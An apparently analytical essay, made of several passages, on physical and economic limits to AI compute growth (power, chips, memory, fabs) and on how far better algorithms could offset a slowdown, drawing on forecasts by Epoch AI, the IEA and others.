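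Some of the waiting before a larger system is built may also be avoidable. Investors might be able to use better benchmarks to predict what the system will earn. Developers can apply for permits before they have the funding, and a government could pay for everything up front. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get* estimated that a national project could, by the end of 2027, reach the training scale otherwise expected around 2030, for a smaller yearly share of US GDP than NASA received during the Apollo programme.

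The best-known counterexample is Colossus, the xAI data centre in Memphis, Tennessee. xAI built it in 122 days, when one to two years was typical, and equipped it with more than 100,000 H100 chips. The company avoided the wait for electricity by installing gas turbines, reportedly without pollution controls (Ostrovsky, 2026, *What you need to know about AI energy use*). Researchers at the University of Tennessee found that nitrogen dioxide, which aggravates lung disease, then spiked in nearby neighbourhoods. A developer can evidently build a data centre very fast if the authorities and the neighbours allow it. But xAI used chips that factories were already making, so its speed doesn't show that anyone could build a chip factory faster.

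### Ordering before the results are in

A long lead time slows growth only if a developer waits for one order to arrive and earn money before placing the next. If the developer instead places an order every two years, each ten times as large as the last, deliveries grow tenfold every two years even if every order takes four years to arrive. If it does wait, and raises its compute tenfold with each order, compute grows by a factor of 10^(1/L) a year, where L is the number of years between orders. That factor is 3.2 for a two-year cycle, 2.2 for a three-year cycle and 1.7 for a cycle of four and a half years.

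Developers have mostly not waited to see what their existing computing capacity earns before adding more. In November 2026 Epoch AI's *AI scaling* listed compute spending as growing 4-fold a year at Anthropic and 3-fold at OpenAI, both faster than the 2.2-fold growth that Edelman and Ho expected to slow down. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023. According to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, OpenAI's Stargate programme had 0.3 gigawatts (GW) of data-centre capacity running in April 2026, with more than 9 GW projected by 2029. It had six more US sites under construction, where work began long before anyone could know what the first 0.3 GW would earn.

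Construction has also gone faster than the table suggests. Epoch AI (2025) reported that a gigawatt-scale data centre can take two years or less to build, and Epoch AI's 2026 tracking shows the largest sites going from empty land to operation within that time. Lead times do cause delays, but so far they have slowed growth less than the lead-time argument implied. The argument would be stronger if investors became cautious and insisted on seeing returns first, and the falls in share prices in October suggest that some are close to doing so.

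### How much electricity AI needs

Data centres of all kinds used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA) in its 2026 report *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. The report projects 950 terawatt-hours for 2030. These totals correspond to average power use of 55 GW in 2025 and 108 GW in 2030. The IEA puts data centres' share of world electricity demand at 1.5% in 2025 and about 3% in 2030.

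The IEA's forecast for electricity use implies that AI computing power will grow more slowly. The IEA reports that electricity use at AI-focused data centres grew by 50% in 2025 and expects it to triple by 2030, which is growth of about 25% a year. Epoch AI finds that the energy efficiency of AI hardware improves by roughly 40% a year. Together these rates would allow compute to grow about 1.7-fold a year, whereas the computing power of newly sold chips has recently grown 2.5-fold a year. If returns to compute are logarithmic, progress from compute would be about 40% slower than at the recent rate. The IEA thinks shortages have made faster growth in electricity use less likely before 2030, though it sees room for faster growth afterwards.

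Epoch AI's figures are much higher than the IEA's. It puts the capacity of the world's AI data centres at about 30 GW at the end of 2025, close to the peak demand of New York State. If the trend of yearly doubling continues, Ostrovsky writes, AI data centres in the United States alone could need 100 GW by 2030. All of American industry used an average of 120 GW in 2025. Part of the gap arises because the IEA measures average use and Epoch AI measures the maximum that a site can draw, but most of it must come from different expectations about AI.

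OpenAI's growth shows why the faster trend can't last long. The table shows how many gigawatts the company would have at the end of each year if its 1.9 GW at the end of 2025 kept tripling annually, as it has recently, or grew at either of two slower rates.

| Path | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power triples every year | 5.7 | 17 | 51 | 154 | 462 |
| Compute triples, efficiency rises 40% a year | 4.1 | 8.7 | 19 | 40 | 86 |
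| Compute grows 2.5-fold, efficiency rises 40% a year | 3.4 | 6.1 | 11 | 19 | 35 |

American power stations produced an average of 477 GW in 2023, so on the first path one company would need nearly all of that output by the end of 2030. A year earlier, it would need more electricity than all of US industry uses. OpenAI's plan for a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027 is probably already below this path.

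The other two rows are less absurd because better chips do more work with the same electricity. Since 2024, the record power for a single data centre has doubled every ten months, and the record computing capacity has doubled every seven. That is 2.3-fold and 3.3-fold growth a year, so efficiency has improved by about 40% a year. Even so, tripling compute every year would take OpenAI to 86 GW by 2030, most of what Ostrovsky's trend allows for all AI companies in the United States combined.

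### Grid connections, turbines and gas

Researchers disagree about whether electricity is the main obstacle. *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, from the Washington policy institute CSIS, assumes that electricity constrains American compute more than anything else does. Epoch AI's *Is almost everyone wrong about America’s AI power problem* (2025) calls power less of a bottleneck than people think.

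The case for the second view is mostly about price. An H100 costs about $30,000 and needs 1.7 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other equipment, so a developer spends over $17,000 on chips for every kilowatt. A gas power station without carbon capture costs about $900 per kilowatt to build. Developers could pay several times the normal price for power and still spend far more on chips. CSIS instead concentrates on "speed-to-power", or how quickly a project can get its electricity, which money does less to improve.

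Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030* found in 2024 that new power stations in the United States waited an average of five years for a grid connection, while transmission lines typically took ten years and transformers up to two. NYU DRI's *Power Is the First AI Policy*, a commentary from a New York University research institute, says that the wait for transformers has since grown to four or five years. It also says that the utility AEP Ohio has paused all new data-centre connections, and that nearly half of the 12 GW of US capacity planned for 2026 faces delays or cancellation. Despite these waits, the largest sites have opened quickly, perhaps because the biggest buyers reserve equipment well in advance and smaller ones do most of the waiting.

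Some developers avoid the grid by burning gas on site. Many are trying this, and worldwide orders for gas turbines rose by 70% in 2025. The IEA's satellite tracking found that only about a fifth of the planned US projects had begun clearing land or building. A site without a grid connection also has to install 30% to 70% more capacity than it uses, to cover breakdowns and sudden swings in demand. The IEA expects on-site gas to supply between 15 and 27 GW of data centres by 2030, at most about a quarter of the 100 GW in Ostrovsky's projection.

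Using the existing grid better might help more. Utilities build it for the few hours of highest demand, and much of it stands idle the rest of the time. Ostrovsky cites an estimate that the grid would have room for another 76 GW if data centres partly shut down during those hours, cutting their yearly consumption by 0.25%, the equivalent of about 22 hours at full load. He notes that companies would already be doing this if it were easy. The power draw of an AI data centre can swing by more than half its capacity within a second, so operators have to install batteries even when they don't plan to shut anything down.

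Adding 100 GW by 2030 would be a very large programme, but not an unheard-of one. Between 2000 and 2010 the United States added 250 GW of gas-fired capacity, or 25 GW a year, and at that pace 100 GW takes four years. The next doubling would require another 100 GW in a single year. Power supply can probably keep up with AI until about 2030, at a high price, but it can't keep doubling every year after that.

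The limit on power at any one site matters less. Ostrovsky expects that training a frontier model could take 10 GW by the end of the decade, more than the roughly 7 GW capacity of the largest US power station, but developers can link distant data centres by fibre-optic cable. Epoch AI calculated in 2024 that synchronising the chips once over an 11,000-kilometre loop would take 0.11 seconds, the time a signal needs for two round trips. A 300-day run could synchronise 240 million times, which would allow a run of about 6×10³¹ FLOP, a hundred thousand times larger than Grok 4's. The cables would also need enormous bandwidth, but Epoch AI thought this would be much easier to arrange than the electricity.

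### Packaging, memory and fabs

A shortage at any stage of chip manufacturing holds up the rest. A chip factory, or fab, prints the processor's circuits on a silicon disc called a wafer. Another company makes high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that supply the processor with data fast enough to keep it busy. Advanced packaging then joins the processor and the memory on a shared base. TSMC makes most of the processors and does much of the packaging.

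Packaging was the tightest constraint at the time of Epoch AI's 2024 study. TSMC could package about 14,000 to 15,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 and expected to reach 33,000 to 35,000 a month by the end of 2024. After that, it planned to expand capacity by 60% a year through 2026. Packaging needs specialised machines and trained staff, but a company can more than double its capacity within a year if customers are willing to pay.

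Memory has been harder to expand. When the study came out, producers had already sold nearly all the high-bandwidth memory they would make until 2026. They were about to double or triple output, largely by converting lines that made ordinary memory, but they can convert each line only once. The IEA reported in April 2026 that a new shortage had developed over the previous six months and would probably last until at least the end of 2027.

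The shortage has not stopped growth. Broadcom, which makes Google's TPU chips, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, with twice the total computing power of the previous quarter's shipments. Large buyers may be getting memory that smaller ones then can't buy. But users want more than the industry can supply. Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI estimate that the number of tokens the world's chips could serve is growing 3- to 4-fold a year, while demand is growing about 10-fold. Their analysis is informal and measures the two quantities in different ways, but the gap is wide.

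Fabs will probably become a more important limit later. AI chips used only a small part of TSMC's most advanced production lines in 2024, and AI companies can outbid other customers for the rest, as Apple took about 90% of the output of the newest process in 2023.

When that spare capacity is gone, production can grow only as fast as fab capacity does. Between 2014 and 2023, TSMC's wafer capacity grew by 8% a year and its capital spending by 15% a year. Epoch AI estimated that if spending grew by 50% a year, capacity might grow by 27%. It also assumed that new generations of chips would raise performance by 44% a year. Combined with that gain, the computing power produced would grow about 1.6-fold a year at the old rate of expansion and 1.8-fold at the faster one. Both figures are probably somewhat high, because part of the gain in performance has come from larger chips, which use up more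 of each wafer.

Extra money takes years to change these rates. Upgrading a fab takes about two years, including 12 to 18 months of waiting for equipment, most of it from the Dutch company ASML. Edelman and Ho estimate that a new fab takes four to five years, including permits, preparation and construction.

### The 2024 forecast for 2030

Epoch AI studied whether training compute could keep growing fourfold a year until 2030. That would take it to about 2×10²⁹ FLOP, 10,000 times the estimate for GPT-4. Epoch calculated the largest training run that each of four constraints would allow.

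| Constraint | Largest run in 2030, in FLOP |
|---|---|
| Power, on one campus | 1×10²⁸ to 3×10²⁹ |
| Power, across many sites | 2×10²⁸ to 2×10³⁰ |
| Chip production | 1×10²⁹ to 5×10³⁰ |
| Training data | 6×10²⁸ to 2×10³² |
| Latency | 3×10³⁰ to 1×10³² |

Epoch AI's 2024 report "Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?" concluded that training compute could keep growing about fourfold a year through 2030, and that power would run short before chips did. Its power estimate starts from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, whose training cluster needed 27 megawatts. By 2030, the trend would lead to a training run of 2×10²⁹ FLOP, 5,000 times larger. The report expected chips to become four times as efficient, less precise arithmetic to halve the power needed, and runs to last three times as long. Together these reduce the power needed by a factor of 24, so the run would need about 200 times as much power as Llama's,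 or close to 6 GW.

Latency is the least familiar constraint. Training adjusts the model after every batch of data, so batches must be processed one after another. Each takes a minimum time because signals must pass through the model's layers in order, and adding chips can't shorten that time. The resulting limit is at least 15 times the size of the training run the study forecast. The wide range for data reflects uncertainty about how much good text, images and video exist, how often a model can reuse them and how compactly it can encode images and video. The study left out AI-generated data.

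Two years after the forecast was made, meeting it requires slower growth. Starting from Grok 4's 5×10²⁶ FLOP in July 2025, the largest training run would have to grow 3-fold a year, rather than 4-fold, to reach 2×10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2030.

Power capacity has grown faster than expected. The study projected that US AI data centres would grow from about 3 GW at the end of 2023 to 30 GW in 2030, which implies about 6.5 GW at the end of 2025. By then, AI data centres worldwide had 30 GW. If half of that was in the United States, as Epoch AI has assumed elsewhere, the actual US figure was around 15 GW. The two US figures may not cover exactly the same equipment, but that is unlikely to explain a more than twofold difference.

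Chip production is also on course to meet the study's middle estimate for 2030, in which one developer could use 100 million H100-equivalents for a single run. That would be about 26% of a world stock of about 385 million. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, so the stock needs to grow 1.8-fold a year to reach that level. It has been growing much faster.

Epoch AI's later report *AI in 2030* again found that the trends could continue to the end of the decade. It listed a change in investors' mood, tight regulation and shortages of chips or energy as the most credible reasons for a slowdown. The 2024 study had deliberately left open whether anyone would pay the hundreds of billions of dollars that the largest run would require.

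### Delays and lasting limits

Most of these shortages are temporary, because investment ends them. Companies can build data centres, packaging lines, memory plants, turbines and transformers within about five years, and high prices give them a reason to. Until supply catches up with demand, compute arrives late and costs more, but a memory shortage that ends in 2028 would hardly affect how much compute the world has in 2035. Transmission lines take longer to build, but developers can often choose sites that don't need new ones.

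Limited leading-edge fab capacity and electricity supply could slow the growth of computing power for a decade. Once AI chips occupy most of the advanced production lines, extra spending can raise output only by paying for new fabs, whose equipment comes from very few suppliers. If US AI data centres reached 100 GW at the end of 2030 and kept doubling every year, by early 2033 they would need as much electricity as the whole country produces today. In 2024, utilities in northern Virginia, which has more data centres than anywhere else in the United States, were planning for their load to grow by 10% to 17% a year. If AI's electricity supply grew at that rate everywhere, and chips kept becoming 40% more energy-efficient each year, computing power would grow by a factor of 1.5 to 1.6 a year.

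The estimate for fabs was 1.6-fold to 1.8-fold, so both limits lead to slower exponential growth at similar rates in the 2030s, not linear growth or a plateau. If returns to compute are logarithmic, progress from compute would fall to between about half and two thirds of its rate under the recent 2.5-fold growth. If spending stopped growing, progress would slow more, because compute would then grow only as fast as price-performance improves, about 1.4-fold a year.

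## Whether better algorithms can make up for slower compute growth

Better algorithms could partly make up for compute growing 1.4-fold a year instead of fivefold, the recent rate for training runs. If developers keep cutting the compute needed for a given capability threefold each year, effective compute grows 3 × 1.4 = 4.2-fold a year, or 0.62 orders of magnitude, and a tenfold increase takes 1.6 years. With compute itself growing fivefold, a tenfold increase takes 0.85 years. On this calculation, an end to spending growth would slow progress by a little less than half.

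The calculation assumes that the threefold gain would continue when compute growth slows. If developers need fast-growing compute to find better methods, or to benefit from them, the gain would shrink along with compute growth.

### How fast methods improve

Researchers usually estimate how fast algorithms improve by comparing the training compute of models that reached about the same capability at different dates. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* collects estimates by Ho and colleagues from 2024 and 2025, by Scher from 2025, and by Whitfill and colleagues, who needed one for their work on time horizons.

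| Estimate | Yearly reduction in compute needed | Stated range |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 |
| Whitfill and colleagues | about 3-fold | 2 to 40 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, main method | 6-fold | 2 to 50 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, direct comparison of models | 10-fold | 2 to 400 |
| Scher, best guess | 20-fold | 2 to 200 |

Epoch AI guesses that better algorithms increase effective compute 10-fold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. If spending stayed flat and chips improved 1.4-fold a year, effective compute would grow tenfold in a little over two years at the low end of that range and in about six months at the high end.

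The ranges are wide because an estimate needs a model's training compute, its release date and a measure of its capability, and all three are available for few models. With so little data, one pair of models can produce an absurd result. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute, which, taken literally, implies a 244-million-fold improvement per year. Statistical models avoid such results but require more assumptions. The 2024 estimate assumed that all developers have equally good methods at any given time, and Parker Whitfill has argued that, because of this assumption, the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower than estimated.

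Another problem is distillation, in which developers train a small model on the output of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's capability with 3% of the training compute, but this apparent thirtyfold gain leaves out the compute that trained the teacher. Distillation reduces the compute an existing capability requires but does much less to improve the most capable models, which is what matters in a slowdown.

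Estimates of algorithmic progress that agree may not support each other, because they can measure different things. The post *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three estimates of 3- to 4-fold a year. Two are for training, while the third, from *The Price of Progress*, is for the cost of running models, which the post says has fallen mostly because of distillation.

Better training data may explain more of the progress than better algorithms do. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) paired published model designs from 2019 to 2025 with public text collections from the same years and trained small models on the combinations, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. Six years of better data reduced the compute needed for a given score 12-fold, compared with 3.7-fold for better designs. Together, they reduced it by a factor of only about 1.57 a year. The experiment tested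 fairly easy skills and left out reinforcement learning, so it probably misses much of the recent progress.

Patel and Han also think many new designs mainly helped developers train enormous models on huge numbers of chips without the process breaking down, rather than improving efficiency. Such work is useful mainly while systems keep growing. Most of the better text collections were more careful selections from the same archive of web pages, and developers can't keep refining that archive forever.

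Beren Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) also attributes most algorithmic progress to data, though he saw signs that algorithms, including better ways of adjusting a model's parameters, were starting to contribute more. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concludes that data shortages would slow AI-driven progress but not stop it.

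### The law of idea production

Economists describe research with an equation that Charles Jones introduced in the 1990s. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, apply it to AI:

*dA/dt = θ · A^φ · F^λ*

A is the quality of methods, measured as a multiple of compute, F is the research input and θ is a constant. The exponent λ is at most 1, because twice as much research at the same time yields less than twice as many results if people duplicate each other's work. The exponent φ describes how past discoveries affect the next ones. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

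*growth rate of A = θ · F^λ / A^β, with β = 1 − φ*

If β is positive, research gets harder as it advances, because people find the easier ideas first.

For methods to improve at a constant rate, the top and bottom of this fraction must grow equally fast. The top grows at λ times the growth rate of research input, and the bottom at β times the growth rate of methods. In the steady state, therefore,

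*growth rate of A = (λ / β) · growth rate of F*

If λ and β are equal, research input has to triple every year for methods to keep improving threefold a year. If the growth rate of input halves, the rate at which methods improve eventually halves too. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker's time-horizon forecast depends on this result.

The law's implications for a compute slowdown depend on the research input. Suppose the input consists entirely of compute for experiments, λ and β are both 1, and compute and methods both tripled each year until year 0. Under these assumptions, methods improve in proportion to all the experimental compute used so far. The table gives illustrative calculations for the same compute paths as the earlier comparison of installed compute, plus a path of constant compute.

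| Compute after year 0 | Methods in year 1 | Year 5 | Year 10 | Improvement during the tenth year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps tripling | 3 | 243 | 59,000 | 3-fold |
| Spending flat, price-performance up 1.4 times a year | 2.8 | 35 | 274 | 1.5-fold |
| Spending and price-performance both flat | 2.7 | 22 | 72 | 1.2-fold |
| Compute itself flat | 2.1 | 6.5 | 12 | 1.1-fold |

Linear growth in compute thus slows the improvement of methods as well. Methods never stop improving, but like compute, they improve as a power of time instead of exponentially. The slowdown is hard to see in the first year, and it would take even longer to appear if λ and β were both smaller.

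If spending stays flat while chips improve, compute grows 92-fold in ten years and algorithmic efficiency grows 274-fold, so effective compute grows about 25,000-fold. If algorithmic efficiency kept tripling every year despite the slower compute growth, effective compute would grow 5.4 million-fold, more than 200 times as much.

If research depends on labour rather than compute, a compute slowdown need not slow the development of better algorithms, as long as the workforce keeps growing. It may not, because a company that can't raise its spending on chips will probably hire more slowly too.

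Better algorithms can reduce the compute each automated researcher needs, so more of them can run on the same stock of chips. If returns to research are high enough, this could lead to self-sustaining acceleration. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) adds that better AI also reduces the share of research tasks that only humans can do. In its model, tasks are complements, so the remaining human tasks limit the gains from automating the others. The model does not include the possibility that experiments become the bottleneck.

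### Gains that appear only at scale

Progress in algorithms can depend on hardware in two ways. Researchers may need compute to test ideas, and some ideas may work only on large systems. Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* lists both alongside theoretical insight, which doesn't depend on hardware. In chess programs and in software for two kinds of mathematical problem, better algorithms contributed about as much to progress as faster hardware did. The similarity would be a coincidence if theory alone had produced the better algorithms, but it makes sense if faster hardware also drove the improvement in algorithms.

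*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) provides stronger evidence. The researchers tried to account for an earlier estimate that methods had become 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They took a small modern model, replaced recent improvements with their older equivalents, and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same loss. Most of these changes affected the compute needed by less than a factor of two. The improvements also overlapped, since their separate gains multiply to a factor of 21.7 but the combined gain over an older design was only 7.9.

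That older design was the LSTM, a network that reads text one token at a time. Language models later switched to the Transformer, which can process all the tokens in a passage together during training. When the researchers trained both at several sizes, the Transformer's advantage grew with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a higher loss and 29 times as much to reach a lower, better one.

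This happens when two designs have different scaling exponents. Suppose the removable loss falls as C^−a for the old design and C^−b for the new one, with b larger than a. If the old design uses compute C, the new one can match it with C/f, where

*f = constant × C^(1 − a/b)*

The gain f rises with compute even if nobody invents anything further, and stops rising when compute does.

Extrapolating the results to the scale of notable models in 2023 gives a total gain of 3,360-fold, or about 2.1-fold a year. The switch to Transformers accounts for 352-fold. Another 3.7-fold comes from the Chinchilla finding that developers should train smaller models on more text, which also matters more at larger scale. Together these two changes make up 88% of the total gain, measured in orders of magnitude.

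A measured rate of progress can therefore depend entirely on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large Transformers that use mixture-of-experts, a design that activates only part of the model for each token. The efficiency of these models rises by 63% a year relative to an LSTM, but they are always twice as efficient as ordinary Transformers, so the growth rate relative to that baseline is zero.

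The calculation at the start of the section may have the same problem. If part of the threefold gain came from making Transformers larger, developers already get that part when they add compute, so multiplying the full gain by the growth in compute counts it twice. Progress during a plateau depends on how fast methods improve at a fixed scale. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the researchers put the gain at only about 20-fold over the decade, or roughly 1.3-fold a year. Patel and Han's 1.57-fold also comes from fixed compute budgets. At those rates, with flat spending and chips improving 1.4-fold a year, a tenfold increase in effective compute would take three to four years rather than 1.6.

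These figures are probably too low for current AI, because neither experiment includes reinforcement learning or training on reasoning. Ho and Berg estimated in 2025 that early reasoning models performed about as well as ten times as much training compute would otherwise have allowed. Epoch AI also observes that capabilities recently rose for a year without much growth in training compute. Scale-dependent designs can't explain that rise, but better data might. A small error in either exponent would also change the total considerably, because the extrapolation from Gundlach's experiments to 2023 models spans about five orders of magnitude.

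Still, scale can affect discovery as well as measurement. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* treats whether the benefits of important advances are visible in small models as central to forecasts of very rapid progress. Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, has described many ideas that look good in small tests and fail in large ones. Other ideas fail in small models but work in large ones. Training GPT-2 to reason would probably have achieved little, so researchers limited to models of that size could have tried the right idea and dropped it.

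### Experiments and researchers

According to Epoch AI, OpenAI used most of its 2024 research and training compute for experiments rather than final training runs. Whitfill and Wu cite a press report that suggests the opposite, with one dollar spent on research compute for every three spent on training. The two sources may define experiments and training runs differently, and no developer publishes figures that would resolve the discrepancy.

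Serving customers also takes chips that could be used for experiments. *Why compute might get 10x more expensive in coming years* cites an Epoch AI estimate that about a quarter of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 went to running models, and suggests that the share is now about half or more among developers. If that share keeps rising while total compute grows slowly, compute for experiments could stop growing before the total does.

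How much this matters depends on whether researchers can replace experiments with more careful work. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is above 1, abundant labour can take the place of scarce compute, but if it is below 1, the scarcer input limits total research input. With σ at 0.5, equal weights and fixed compute, unlimited labour would at most double research input. With σ at 1, which *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) assumes, a hundred times the labour would multiply research input by ten.

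Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that period, compute became much cheaper relative to salaries, and the companies used much more of it per employee. The resulting estimate of 2.58 implies that labour can easily replace compute.

They then assumed that researchers need experiments close to the size of the largest models. Such experiments became more expensive relative to a researcher's salary as models grew, and under this assumption the estimate of σ fell to −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that labour can't replace these experiments at all.

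The data are too weak to show which of the two models is right. Whitfill and Wu had no separate figures for research compute, so they set it at a third of training compute for every company in every year. They acknowledge that this estimate could be badly wrong. It also puts training compute on both sides of the equation in the model based on large experiments, which makes the fit look better than it is.

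Even if σ is close to zero, a plateau in compute need not slow algorithmic progress in that model. The largest training run would also stop growing, so a company could still run as many experiments of that size as before. But hiring more people or running more automated researchers would not speed up progress.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that models the automation of AI research, used interviews and surveys to estimate the same trade-off. In its model, ten times as much compute for experiments raises research input about 2.5-fold. A hundred times as many parallel coders raises it only two- or threefold, and extra coding labour can never raise it more than 15-fold. If compute and staff grow at likely rates, about 70% of the growth in research input comes from compute.

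These weights give a result between the two extremes. The table shows the long-run rates, assuming flat spending, chips that improve 1.4-fold a year, a research workforce that keeps growing as before, and methods that previously improved threefold a year.

| What drives better methods | Improvement in methods | Growth in effective compute | Wait for a factor of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour alone | 3-fold | 4.2-fold | 1.6 years |
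| Compute and labour, with the AI Futures Project's weights | 1.9-fold | 2.6-fold | 2.4 years |
| Compute alone | 1.4-fold | 2.0-fold | 3.4 years |

Progress that takes 0.85 years when compute grows fivefold would be about half as fast in the first case, a little over a third as fast in the second and a quarter as fast in the third. The second case is the most plausible, though its weights come mostly from researchers' opinions. In that case, better methods would make up for part of the lost growth in compute, but much less than they would if they kept improving threefold.

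### A tenfold cut in research compute

The AI Futures Model has also been used to simulate a developer suddenly losing 90% of its research and training compute. In the simulation, the company cuts compute for experiments, automated researchers and final training runs by the same proportion, then holds it at the lower level. This would make progress an estimated 6 times slower (80% range of 3.5 to 8) than if the company had frozen its compute without a cut.

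The result depends on how the forecasting model combines compute with methods. Forecasters usually multiply all the compute a company has ever used for training by the quality of its current methods. This gives the wrong answer when compute is suddenly cut. If they divide past compute by ten, predicted capability collapses immediately, even though the company still has its best AI model. If they leave past compute unchanged, the calculation treats every new method as if it also improved training that finished years ago, so the cut seems to slow progress by only about half or less.

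The modified model applies new methods to new compute only. If T is the training compute used per year and S the efficiency of methods, the effective training compute E of the best model grows by

*dE/dt = T · S*

The rate of progress is the growth rate of E, which is g = T · S / E. A tenfold cut in T immediately divides g by ten. As methods keep improving, g recovers according to

*dg/dt = g · (n − g)*

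where n is the growth rate of T · S. With T frozen, only methods still grow, so g settles at the rate at which they improve. That rate is itself lower than before, because the company can run fewer experiments.

The size of the lasting slowdown, N, follows from comparing the two companies at the same level of capability. The company with less compute gets there later and has had more time to improve its methods. If those methods are q times better, its progress is slower by a factor of

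*N = 10 / q*

because it has a tenth of the training compute but uses it q times as efficiently. In the long run, its methods must also improve N times more slowly. If the cut reduces research input by a factor of ρ, then

*N = ρ · q^β*

because further improvements are harder to find when methods are already better. Eliminating q gives

*N = (ρ · 10^β)^(1/(1+β))*

With the AI Futures Project's present-day estimate of 2.5 for ρ, the formula gives these slowdowns:

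| β, how quickly ideas get harder to find | Slowdown from a tenfold cut |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.0 times |
| 1 | 5.0 times |
| 2 | 6.3 times |
| 5 | 7.9 times |

If ideas never got harder to find, progress would slow by the same factor as research input fell, which is 2.5 in this case. The slowdown would approach the full factor of ten if ideas got harder to find extremely quickly, because better methods could then hardly help.

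Most of the uncertainty in the simulations comes from how fast methods improve today, because rapid progress implies that new ideas are not getting harder to find very quickly. The other main parameter is how strongly research input depends on experiments, which the modellers estimated by polling AI researchers. The timing of the cut matters less. At the central parameter values, the slowdown stays between 5.2 and about 6 however capable AI is when the cut comes. If the cut comes two years before AI can fully automate coding, the median slowdown is about 5.

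A company could probably reduce the damage by protecting its most valuable uses of compute instead of cutting everything equally. But the model treats all training as one continuous run, and developers sometimes have to start from scratch, for instance to adopt a new architecture. This would take far longer with a tenth of the compute.

Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose deliberately reducing research compute. AI companies would publish audited figures on how they use their chips and, from January 2027, use no more than 15% of their compute for work that makes AI more capable. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that this would delay an intelligence explosion (AI rapidly improving itself) by a year.

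An economic slowdown would be more gradual than any of these cuts, and nobody would lose existing chips. The choice of formula would then make little difference in the long run. If training compute grows steadily, g settles at the growth rate of compute plus the growth rate of methods, as in the usual calculation. With chips improving 1.4-fold a year and methods 1.9-fold, effective compute grows about 2.6-fold a year under both formulas.

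## Forecasts of the delay from a compute slowdown

If effective compute grows 2.6-fold a year instead of fifteenfold, it still reaches any given level, but later. The further away that level was when growth slowed, the longer the delay. In November 2025, Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker estimated such delays for METR's time horizon, using OpenAI's spending plans. Some of their inputs are now out of date, but their forecast is explicit enough to check against a year of new data.

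### From compute growth to time horizons

The forecast starts from two trends that look exponential. Horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, according to *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), by METR's Thomas Kwa and colleagues. OpenAI's research and training compute also grew at a roughly constant rate from 2018 to 2025. The compute figures are partly guesswork, because Whitfill and colleagues took spending data from OpenAI's tax filings and from Epoch AI, then converted dollars into FLOP by guessing which chips the company used, what it paid for them and how much of their capacity it used.

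They assume that the horizon Y depends only on effective compute, which is training compute C multiplied by the quality of methods A. In terms of growth rates,

*growth of Y = γ · (growth of C + growth of A)*

where γ is the percentage by which the horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%. For A they use the idea-production law with experimental compute as the only input, so in the long run methods improve at λ/β times the growth rate of compute for experiments. If the developer always splits its compute between experiments and training in the same proportions, then

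*growth of Y = γ · (1 + λ/β) · growth of compute*

Horizons and compute both grew at constant rates, so γ must have been constant too. This means the horizon was proportional to a power of effective compute. If γ stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon.

The two trends alone can't show that growth in compute caused methods to improve, because they would look the same if researchers' ideas had driven the improvement while compute grew alongside. The causal claim comes from the assumption that compute for experiments, rather than labour, limits research. This assumption also rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve AI software ever faster on a fixed stock of chips. Whitfill and colleagues say their forecast holds only until something like that begins.

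They tested whether γ is constant by comparing models within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. Apart from the levelling off at the top, a single value fitted the 30 data points well over about four orders of magnitude of compute, with an R² of 0.949 after the correction for training text. The estimated γ was about 0.45, so ten times the training compute multiplies the horizon by about 2.8. Because methods hardly varied within a family, the test can't show whether experiments drive better methods, which is the more disputed assumption.

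### Why distant milestones slip the most

The horizon forecast uses OpenAI's projected spending up to 2030, which the news site *The Information* reported in September 2025. The forecast assumes that price-performance keeps improving at its 2018–2025 rate and that, after 2030, compute keeps growing at its 2029–2030 rate. Under these assumptions, compute growth stays close to its old rate until about 2028 and then slows.

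AI would then complete one-month tasks at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. For one-week tasks the delay is two years, and for one-month tasks at 80% reliability it is seven. A short calculation explains why the delays differ so much. Suppose the old trend would reach a milestone in year t, but growth becomes s times slower in year t₀. The remaining t − t₀ years of progress then take s times as long, so

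*delay = (s − 1) · (t − t₀)*

The slowdown barely delays a milestone that was due just after it begins. If growth becomes three times slower, a milestone that was due two years into the slowdown arrives four years late. Horizons at 80% reliability are shorter than those at 50%, so they reach any given length later, and more of their growth happens during the slowdown.

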